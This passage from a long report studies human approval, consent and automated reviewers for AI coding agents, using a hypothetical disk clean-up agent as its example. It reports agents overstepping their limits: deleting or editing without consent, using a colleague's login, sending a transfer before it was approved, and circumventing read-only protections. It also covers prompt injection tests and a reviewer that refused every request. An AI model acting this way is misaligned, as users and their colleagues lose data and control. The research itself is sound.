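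Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later experiment supports that. Anthropic would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less once it has been reliable. Psychologists studied it in settings such as aviation long before language models existed. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, mainly when they had other tasks to attend to at the same time. A person who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a piece of software is dividing their attention in the same way.

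Even a diligent engineer may stop checking an agent's actions carefully. Checking a deletion properly might take her five minutes, and after two hundred good deletions she can reasonably expect to find nothing wrong with the next one. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver something, read nothing at all.

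*Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial process control, describes a slower effect. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare emergencies, but the routine work was what kept them good at handling emergencies. Jarmak applies this by analogy to people who review coding agents, and concedes that nobody has measured the effect there. It seems plausible for the storage company. An engineer who cleans up disks by hand learns which departments keep odd archives. After a year of approving lists, she may no longer know, and a replacement who only approves lists will never learn.

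### Making checks cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, the remedy is to make it easier. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when verification took less effort or mistakes had greater consequences. Explanations helped only when they changed how the effort of checking compared with the consequences of a mistake.

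The experiment by Hossain and colleagues applied the idea to agents. Eighty unpaid volunteers, twenty for each design of prompt, made twelve decisions each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
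| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design shows the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to notice that the user had forbidden this.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last design led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. A prompt also can't display a consequence until software has found it. The software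 built for this detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would see no warning about the rest.

For the storage agent, a better prompt would show when someone last opened the disk, which department pays for it, and whether a backup exists. At the speeds in the table, forty such decisions would take about 22 minutes, compared with 11 for the bare prompts. That is bearable for a month, but perhaps not indefinitely.

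### Forcing people to think

A harsher remedy is to prevent the reviewer from approving without thinking. For example, she might have to give her own answer before she sees the AI's, or name the evidence behind her approval. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind in 2021 with 199 participants. According to Jarmak, the measures reduced overreliance on the AI, which explanations had failed to do, but didn't eliminate it. The most effective measures were also the least popular, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

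A company that judges its approval screen by user satisfaction will therefore tend to remove the parts that work. Jarmak also warns that a device may do well in an experiment, but that experienced reviewers may later learn to type something meaningless into the box. Both problems are reasons to use such devices sparingly. The engineer could mark up the disk inventory herself once a week, before she opens the agent's list. This would maintain her knowledge of the disks, and comparing the two lists would show where she and the agent disagree.

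The participants in the 2021 study judged an AI's advice, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for people who supervise an agent through a long job.

### Measuring the reviewer

A company that relies on a reviewer should check that she still examines what she approves. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose recording how long each decision takes, how often the reviewer refuses, and how often she opens the evidence. Their system would stop accepting new automated routines without review if approvals came within seconds, nobody opened the evidence, and a quarter passed without a refusal. They report no results for this design.

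All three signals are ambiguous. An expert may be fast because she knows the disks, and a reviewer whose agent is very good may have nothing to refuse. A reviewer who learns that the company counts how often she opens the evidence can open it without reading it.

A more direct test copies Anthropic's method. The company could occasionally add a disk that is plainly in use to the agent's list, with its deletion secretly blocked, and count how often the engineer objects. Twenty decoys would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most of them from one who, like Anthropic's testers, would be expected to catch about three. The engineer should know that decoys exist, but not where they are. Knowing this will probably make her more attentive, so the company has to keep using decoys for as long as it relies on her.

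### What a month of attended running is worth

Suppose the storage agent runs attended for a month and quarantines two hundred disks, and the engineer approves every one. The company has seen that the login works, that the agent can carry out the action, and that no report broke within the month. It observed these results directly, so they hold even if the engineer barely checked the requests.

The log also shows how often the agent needed her. In its February study, Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. The engineer can answer such a question in a few seconds and forget about it, but at night it would hold up the job until morning. If the agent asked something on most days, it isn't ready to run alone, even if it picks disks well.

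The month is much weaker evidence that the two hundred choices were right. An approval shows only that one person did not object, so a track record of approvals is only as reliable as the reviewing. As Jarmak points out, a series of decisions by one reviewer measures the reviewer and the system together. A different engineer or a new version of the model could produce a different record.

The disks are still in quarantine, so the company can check the first engineer's approvals. It could give thirty of the disks to a second engineer who hasn't seen the agent's reasons, and ask her to find out from scratch whether anyone needs them. If she finds two that someone still needs, the first engineer approved both by mistake, and the company has a problem with its reviewing as well as with its agent.

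## Consent: who permits what, and how far a permission reaches

Pressing "allow" is an approval, but it amounts to consent only if the person pressing it has the right to decide, knows roughly what will happen, and agrees to that action or to a stated widening of the agent's freedom. A default that nobody changed is weaker than an approval, because nobody has acted.

A storage agent can delete a disk with an engineer's consent, with only the engineer's approval, or with neither. An engineer who looks up the disk before pressing "allow" has consented, while one who presses it while distracted by a phone call has only approved. If a software update turned off the agent's prompts, the agent can delete the disk without the engineer doing either.

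### What a full consent contains

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, lists what users should know when they authorise an agent. They should know which agent it is, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need a separate confirmation. For the storage agent, a written consent might read:

> The storage agent may delete disks that belong to the web team, that no server has used for ninety days, and that have a backup. It may delete up to five a night until 31 March. It must ask before doing anything else. The head of the web team gives this permission and can end it at any time by disabling the agent's login.

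The head of the web team can give permission for the web team's disks but not the accountants'. On shared systems, the decision may be split among several people. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a platform where scientists use coding agents on shared computers. Each agent has only its user's privileges, the user approves actions that change anything, and the institution can disable any agent.

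A user cannot consent on a colleague's behalf. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model play the user from there. In one scenario, the user's login fails while the agent is submitting work, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. The user wanted the work submitted, but only the colleague could agree to have it appear under her name.

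One agent also cannot consent for another. When an agent hands part of a job to a helper, the helper receives the agent's instructions where a user's would normally appear, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the mode's automated reviewer therefore checks the handover, while it can still tell the agent's choices from the user's.

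Consent can cover one action, a class of actions, or a whole mode of working. Even consent to one action can depend on details such as the amount. In a test from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent then found evidence for a larger sum, asked for approval to send $51,800, and sent it about three minutes before the manager approved. The benchmark gave the agent no credit, which seems right, because the manager could still have refused.

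In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. Some said they look mainly at one part, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Careful readers can still be misled. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories about products where an approval led to a lasting effect outside its scope. In twelve, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, something such as a script or a setting changed after the approval, and the product still accepted the earlier approval. The study selected advisories with this fault, so they don't show how common it is.

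**How long permission lasts.** If the engineer approves a list of disks at four in the afternoon, someone may start using one of them before the agent runs at two. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes checking permission again when an action takes effect. In one example, new evidence lowers an agent's trading limit while its order waits in a queue, and the system rejects the order even though nobody has edited the policy. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

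The agent can change too, for example when its vendor replaces the model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) sets out formally when an old permission should survive such a change, but does not measure how often one survives when it shouldn't. An agent can also keep acting after its permission should have ended. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "time drift" for an agent that schedules follow-ups to a one-time task. If the engineer asks for one clean-up and the storage agent schedules one every night, she hasn't agreed to the later ones, even though each may be reasonable.

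*Delegation Rights* holds that withdrawing permission should disable the agent's credentials, stop any actions waiting to run and, where applicable, trigger data deletion. This is hard when a job involves several services and agents, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the withdrawal may not reach all of them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke permissions, but few of the research designs do.

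A refusal also needs a scope, because agents look for ways around it. Salerno and colleagues distinguish "you may not read my passwords file" from "do nothing that requires my password".

### Instructions that leave the scope open

Most people type a short instruction rather than spell out what they permit, so the agent has to work out how far the permission reaches. Anthropic's post discusses several such cases, some adapted from its internal incident log.

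A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on shared code, and it can exist both on a developer's machine and on the team's server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user had agreed to a clean-up, but she may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and deleting the others could destroy her colleagues' work. Her request allowed the agent to list the old branches, but it didn't cover deleting any from the server until she had seen that list.

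Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job she meant. If it guessed wrong, the job may have belonged to someone else, in which case she had no right to cancel it.

"Can we fix this?" is harder, because in ordinary speech it is often a polite request. Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat it as a question. This will sometimes block what the user wanted, but if she is at her desk, she only has to send one more message. Agents often make the opposite mistake and act when the user has only asked a question. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, and the agents still changed files in 6 of 100 sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra, 15 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 with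 Kimi K3. One agent, asked how feasible a change was, replied that it had already made it. A human checker reviewed ten sessions and disagreed with the automated judge on three, where the agent had made only trivial edits to comments or documentation.

Mistaking a question for permission is worse at night, when nobody is there to correct the agent. If someone writes "do we still need the old payroll disks?" in a ticket and the storage agent picks it up at two in the morning, the agent should answer the question and leave the disks alone.

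In the last case, a user approves one action and the agent later does something similar. Anthropic holds that one approval doesn't establish a pattern. A stronger rule would be that even a pattern isn't consent. Salerno and colleagues argue that people who repeatedly click "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so a tool shouldn't infer that they want it to make the same decision for them in future. If the storage company wants a standing permission, it has to ask the engineer for one.

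### Why reviewers see the danger but misjudge the consent

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The reviewer let through 17% of them (about nine). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. Anthropic calls such misleading signs of consent "approval-shaped evidence". With so few misses, "most" could mean five or six, so the finding is only suggestive.

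It is plausible, though, because judging danger and judging consent require different information. A reviewer can often see from the command alone that a force-push is dangerous. To judge consent, it has to compare the command with what the user meant, which the user may never have stated.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these, the agent broke a limit stated neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous,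 so the proportion would probably be lower in ordinary work.

Anthropic's reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied literally, this rule would stop the storage agent from deleting anything, because its job is to choose which disks to delete. A background agent therefore needs consent to a rule for choosing targets. Yang and colleagues tested statements that name the permitted environment, owner and component but not the individual targets. With the original requests, 91 of 384 tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope, and none did after one such statement was added to each request. When automated reviewers judged the original actions again with the statements added, they also wrongly approved fewer actions and wrongly rejected fewer.

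*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from experiments that gave agents harmless tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code went too far in 0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues, went too far in at most 4.5% of runs.

Agents don't reliably become more careful when more is at stake. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and they were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to shared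 systems.

The storage company should therefore write down the scope before the first armed run. The results of Yang and colleagues are probably a best case, because they took their statements from the answer key, and a real engineer will forget something, perhaps the disk that the accountants open once a year.

Agents may break even a written limit. When Lim and Neo's agents needed to edit a read-only file, they tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against this, two of the models stopped trying completely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

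### How standing rules widen a permission

A standing rule lets an agent take a particular kind of action without asking again. Claude Code users can write such rules for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

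Many of these rules allow far more than the users who wrote them probably intended. About 5% of users allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules that were equivalent in practice, such as permission to run anything with Python. A developer might write that rule to stop prompts about running tests, but it also lets the agent run a new Python program it has written to delete files or upload data. If both percentages refer to all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule had in effect allowed any shell command.

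Some users went further. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Bypassing the checks can be sensible on a throwaway machine with nothing valuable on it, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran on one. The figures also don't show how many users understood their own rules. It seems unlikely that 43% of users deliberately decided to let an agent run any program.

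A user reaches a rule like this in small steps. She agrees to one command, then to that command every time, then to anything that starts with the same word. She never has to decide whether to give the agent unrestricted control of her machine. At the storage company, a rule that lets the agent run Python would also let it delete disks through a Python program, if its login allowed deletion, without triggering the prompt for the ordinary delete command.

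People without a software background seem to do the reverse when asked to write rules. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This postponed most decisions without improving them. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the user's request and still ran, the participants had personally approved 133. When asked about such an action, they approved it about two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action individually. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the reason.

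A standing rule is closer to consent if it names the command, the target and an end date. A rule like "The agent may run the test suite in this project until Friday" is tedious to write, but the person who writes it can tell what it allows.

### The default changes of August and October 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default in August, according to its announcement that month.

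| 2026 | Change | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview for Claude Code on the Team plan | Users had to enable auto mode and then select it |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users | Users could still choose whether to use it |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Users who had set no default got a notice and had to switch back if they wanted prompts |
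| Week after 22 October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans | Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators an email before their default changed |

In August, users who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt to switch. Nothing changed for those who had pinned a default or whose Team administrator had set one. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise and API customers at first, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month.

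*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. It also says that the settings files in a code project cannot switch a user into auto mode or the mode that bypasses checks, so a stranger who writes a project cannot consent for the people who download it. But when Claude Code ignores a project's setting for auto mode, it uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode.

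### Whether notice and an opt-out are enough

Most users didn't choose the old default of approval prompts either. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, those prompts stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Auto mode is more restrictive for people who had been bypassing all checks. While on, it also suspends the broadest standing permissions, such as one that lets Claude run any Python program without review. Users who dislike auto mode can switch back with a keyboard shortcut. Asking everyone to click "I agree" might add little, since *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that cookie banners led people to click out of habit rather than give informed consent.

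People who liked the prompts had no reason to pin them, because the prompts were already the default. In the settings, they look the same as people who had never thought about it, so the change moved both groups. The first group isn't tiny, since 22.4% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Anthropic acknowledges in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but a default cannot identify the users who are making them.

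Anthropic also gains from the switch because it sells the model that does the work. It reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. A company that profits from more autonomy shouldn't treat its customers' silence as a request for it, though the profit doesn't make its safety evidence wrong.

In August, Claude Code could reach the same files and services as before, and the main change was who reviewed its actions. A clear notice and an easy opt-out seem acceptable for that kind of change when developers can restore their code from an earlier version. They are not enough when an agent receives new credentials or first runs alone with the power to delete, because people who don't object may not have read the notice, and the loss could be permanent.

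A positive act also takes little effort there, because such steps are rare. The engineer would make one decision for each action class instead of answering forty prompts a night, and the company could record each decision, as some proposals for promoting agents require. The company should also make sure that a vendor's update cannot promote its agent by accident. In Claude Code, administrators can pin the default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

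### People who never dealt with the agent

An agent's actions can affect people who have never heard of it, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should govern those effects. American courts have faced a version of this question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's agent uses its customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them, and Amazon objected.

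In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains the court's view that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account on a website that prohibits it, even with the user's permission. On this view, both the user and the website have to consent.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, quotes the judges as calling the agent "a tool, not a person" under the statute.

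The ruling doesn't mean that Amazon consented. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction under two anti-hacking laws, and that the court sent the case back for further proceedings. The ruling leaves open whether a website's owner has other grounds to object. Ballard Spahr notes that the judges relied partly on the way the system passed screen information through the user's own device. A court might therefore rule differently on a background agent that works on a vendor's servers while the user's laptop is shut.

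Whatever the law turns out to be, no website owner can consider every agent that visits, but owners can refuse agents in general by blocking them or prohibiting them in the site's terms. An operator who takes consent seriously would not look for a way around such a refusal. *Delegation Rights* recommends that users separately confirm any message or transaction that materially affects third parties. This is useful because it makes the user think about those people, but it doesn't let the third parties themselves consent or refuse.

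Outsiders are easier to ask when they work in the same building. The storage company could email every department a list of disks and delete any that nobody claims within thirty days. This again relies on notice and an opt-out, but these people never chose to use the agent, and the accountants may well ignore an email about disk identifiers. The company could accept that risk for disks with a backup, but for the others it should find a named owner and wait for their approval.

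## Automated reviewers in place of a human approver

After the head of the web team agrees that the storage agent may delete certain disks, something still has to check each deletion against what she agreed to. An engineer can do this during the day, but nobody is available at two in the morning. An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in a person's place. It gives the company a stage between having a person supervise the agent and letting it act entirely alone.

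People were already skipping approval checks before automated reviewers existed. Users of OpenAI's Codex could either approve every step outside its sandbox or switch to Full Access, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes frustrated users who chose Full Access, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI who had allowed every command that began with "python". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written on Anthropic's behalf, argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Both companies have an interest in saying that manual approval is a burden, because they profit when their agents run for longer, but the complaint fits what users were already doing.

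### How auto mode decides

Anthropic published the design of Claude Code's auto mode on 25 March 2026. When the agent proposes an action, the following happens:

1. Claude Code lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with anything the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. It lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those with version control.
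3. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of helper agents, to a fast filter. This is a model that answers with a single yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the same model gets the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

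The model works from a list of actions to block, which a company can edit. In March the list had more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code and bypassing other people's review. The list has since grown, and according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode by default also blocks deleting stored data and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

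That is a fair description of the storage agent's whole job. Under the default rules, the agent could do very little until the company wrote an exception. This is inconvenient but useful, because an exception specifying which disks the agent may delete is almost written consent.

The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whereas in March it ran on Sonnet 4.6. If it returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which the reviewer enforces until they lift them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold, which is good advice for a job that runs all night.

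### Why the reviewer doesn't get the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes what the agent wrote about those actions, because an agent working to finish a job can produce a persuasive argument that the user must have agreed to the next step. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

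When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to what the reviewer saw, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When Anthropic took away the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, a reviewer that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same recorded actions with and without tool results, and spelled out the limits of the user's permission. The models approved 60% of the job cancellations that fell outside those limits when they lacked tool results, and 4% when they had them. Tool results make a difference here because the command contains only a number, and the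 job owner's name is in a listing that the agent read earlier.

The storage agent's delete command likewise contains only a disk identifier. The inventory lists the disk's owner, date of last use and backup, so a reviewer that never receives the inventory can't apply a permission that depends on them. Claude Code partly solves this by letting a company's own software attach a note to a tool's result for the reviewer to read. But for conditions this exact, an ordinary program could check all three before any deletion, and would make fewer mistakes than a model.

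### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked (real traffic) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
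| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check only receives actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the filter let through. Adding the check can therefore only reduce false blocks and increase misses.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are overeager. At the published rates, the full system would miss about 1.7 of those 10 and wrongly block about 40 of the other 9,990 (0.4%). The filter alone would miss about 0.7 and wrongly block about 850. The reasoning check therefore adds about one miss a day and prevents about 810 wrongful blocks.

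That tradeoff is probably a good one for ordinary programming. A false block usually means one retry, but if a filter stopped one action in twelve, people would go back to turning the checks off. The tradeoff is a bad one for a disk with no backup, and the company can avoid it there because Claude Code users can write an "ask" rule that requires a prompt to a person even in auto mode.

The figure of 10 overeager actions is invented, and the 17% is uncertain. It represents nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses a day in the example. (The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined,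 the reviewer misjudged consent rather than danger.

### Auto-review and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex relies first on its sandbox, which the computer's operating system enforces. By default, the agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace. Users can change these limits, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces them on macOS, Linux and Windows.

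The reviewer acts only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, for example to run a command or edit a file outside it, or to reach a blocked network address. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's limits stay the same, and a second Codex agent answers the requests that would have gone to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

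| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests at the boundary would have interrupted somebody. Only three did, or 240 times fewer. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction at roughly 200 times, but note that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

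In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic actions caused by prompt injection, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack. When the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. The researchers often agreed that the cases the reviewer let through weren't serious enough to stop, but the lower figure is still more relevant to a company whose agent deletes disks.

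Auto-review's miss rate on overeager actions, just under 10%, can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic, Anthropic's were real, and nobody ran both reviewers on both sets. Auto mode also did better on Anthropic's synthetic cases than on its real ones.

The companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, for example to find out who owns a disk. The drawback is that it reads text that an outsider may have written.

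A sandbox also sorts actions by where they happen, not by what they do. The storage agent has to contact the cloud provider to fetch its inventory. If the company permits the provider's address, the agent can also send delete commands there, and Auto-review may never receive them. To prevent this, the company would need to give the agent a read-only login inside the sandbox and keep the login that can delete outside it.

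When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary with narrow permissions rather than teaching the reviewer to approve more. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several other layers in the company's own setup. Administrators prevent staff from switching the sandbox off, and a network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When security software raises an alert, another AI system reads the agent's logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

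Claude Code has a sandbox too, which users can combine with auto mode. A sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent lists the addresses the command needs, the reviewer judges the list together with the command, and an approved list applies only to that command.

### An independent test with vague requests

The error rates above come from the companies that sell the reviewers. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published tests of newer versions, with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. (In April, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.) They recorded each agent's actions on operations tasks, then had the product's own reviewer judge those actions with and without a statement of what the user permitted.

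| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With a scope statement | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With a scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The results for the original requests are far worse than either company's figures, mainly because this benchmark leaves most limits unstated. They show how little a reviewer protects a user who hasn't stated her limits, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary work.

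The verdicts were also inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's own tests at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. On the vague requests, a stronger model didn't help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused all 197 requests for a reasoned decision, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

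Some of Codex's remaining errors come from how it weighs consent against danger. In one run with scope statements, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. A small effect doesn't replace the owner's consent when an action needs it, though many human colleagues would reason as the reviewer did. A company that takes the stricter view has to write it into the reviewer's policy.

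### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Tests measure how a reviewer handles a chosen set of actions. For real use, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to Anthropic using their data for training and analysis. On the severity scale, 0 was an action like overwriting a scratch file, and 10 was irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. The two percentages cover harm rated 7 or higher, and auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

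These are shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures how often an ordinary session goes wrong. Comparing them also assumes that the safety systems flag sessions in the same way in both modes, and Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If an attempt that auto mode blocked could get a session flagged, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would by itself lower its percentage. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

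The analysis is still some evidence that auto mode does no more damage than having users click to approve commands. It agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. The size of the difference in real use is much less certain.

### The prompt injection tests

Auto mode has a separate defence against instructions planted in what the agent reads. A scanner checks web pages, files and other tool results before they reach the agent, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The reviewer then judges whatever the agent decides to do.

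Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare this defence with Codex's. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or fraud.

| | With the automated reviewer | With permission checks off |
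|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

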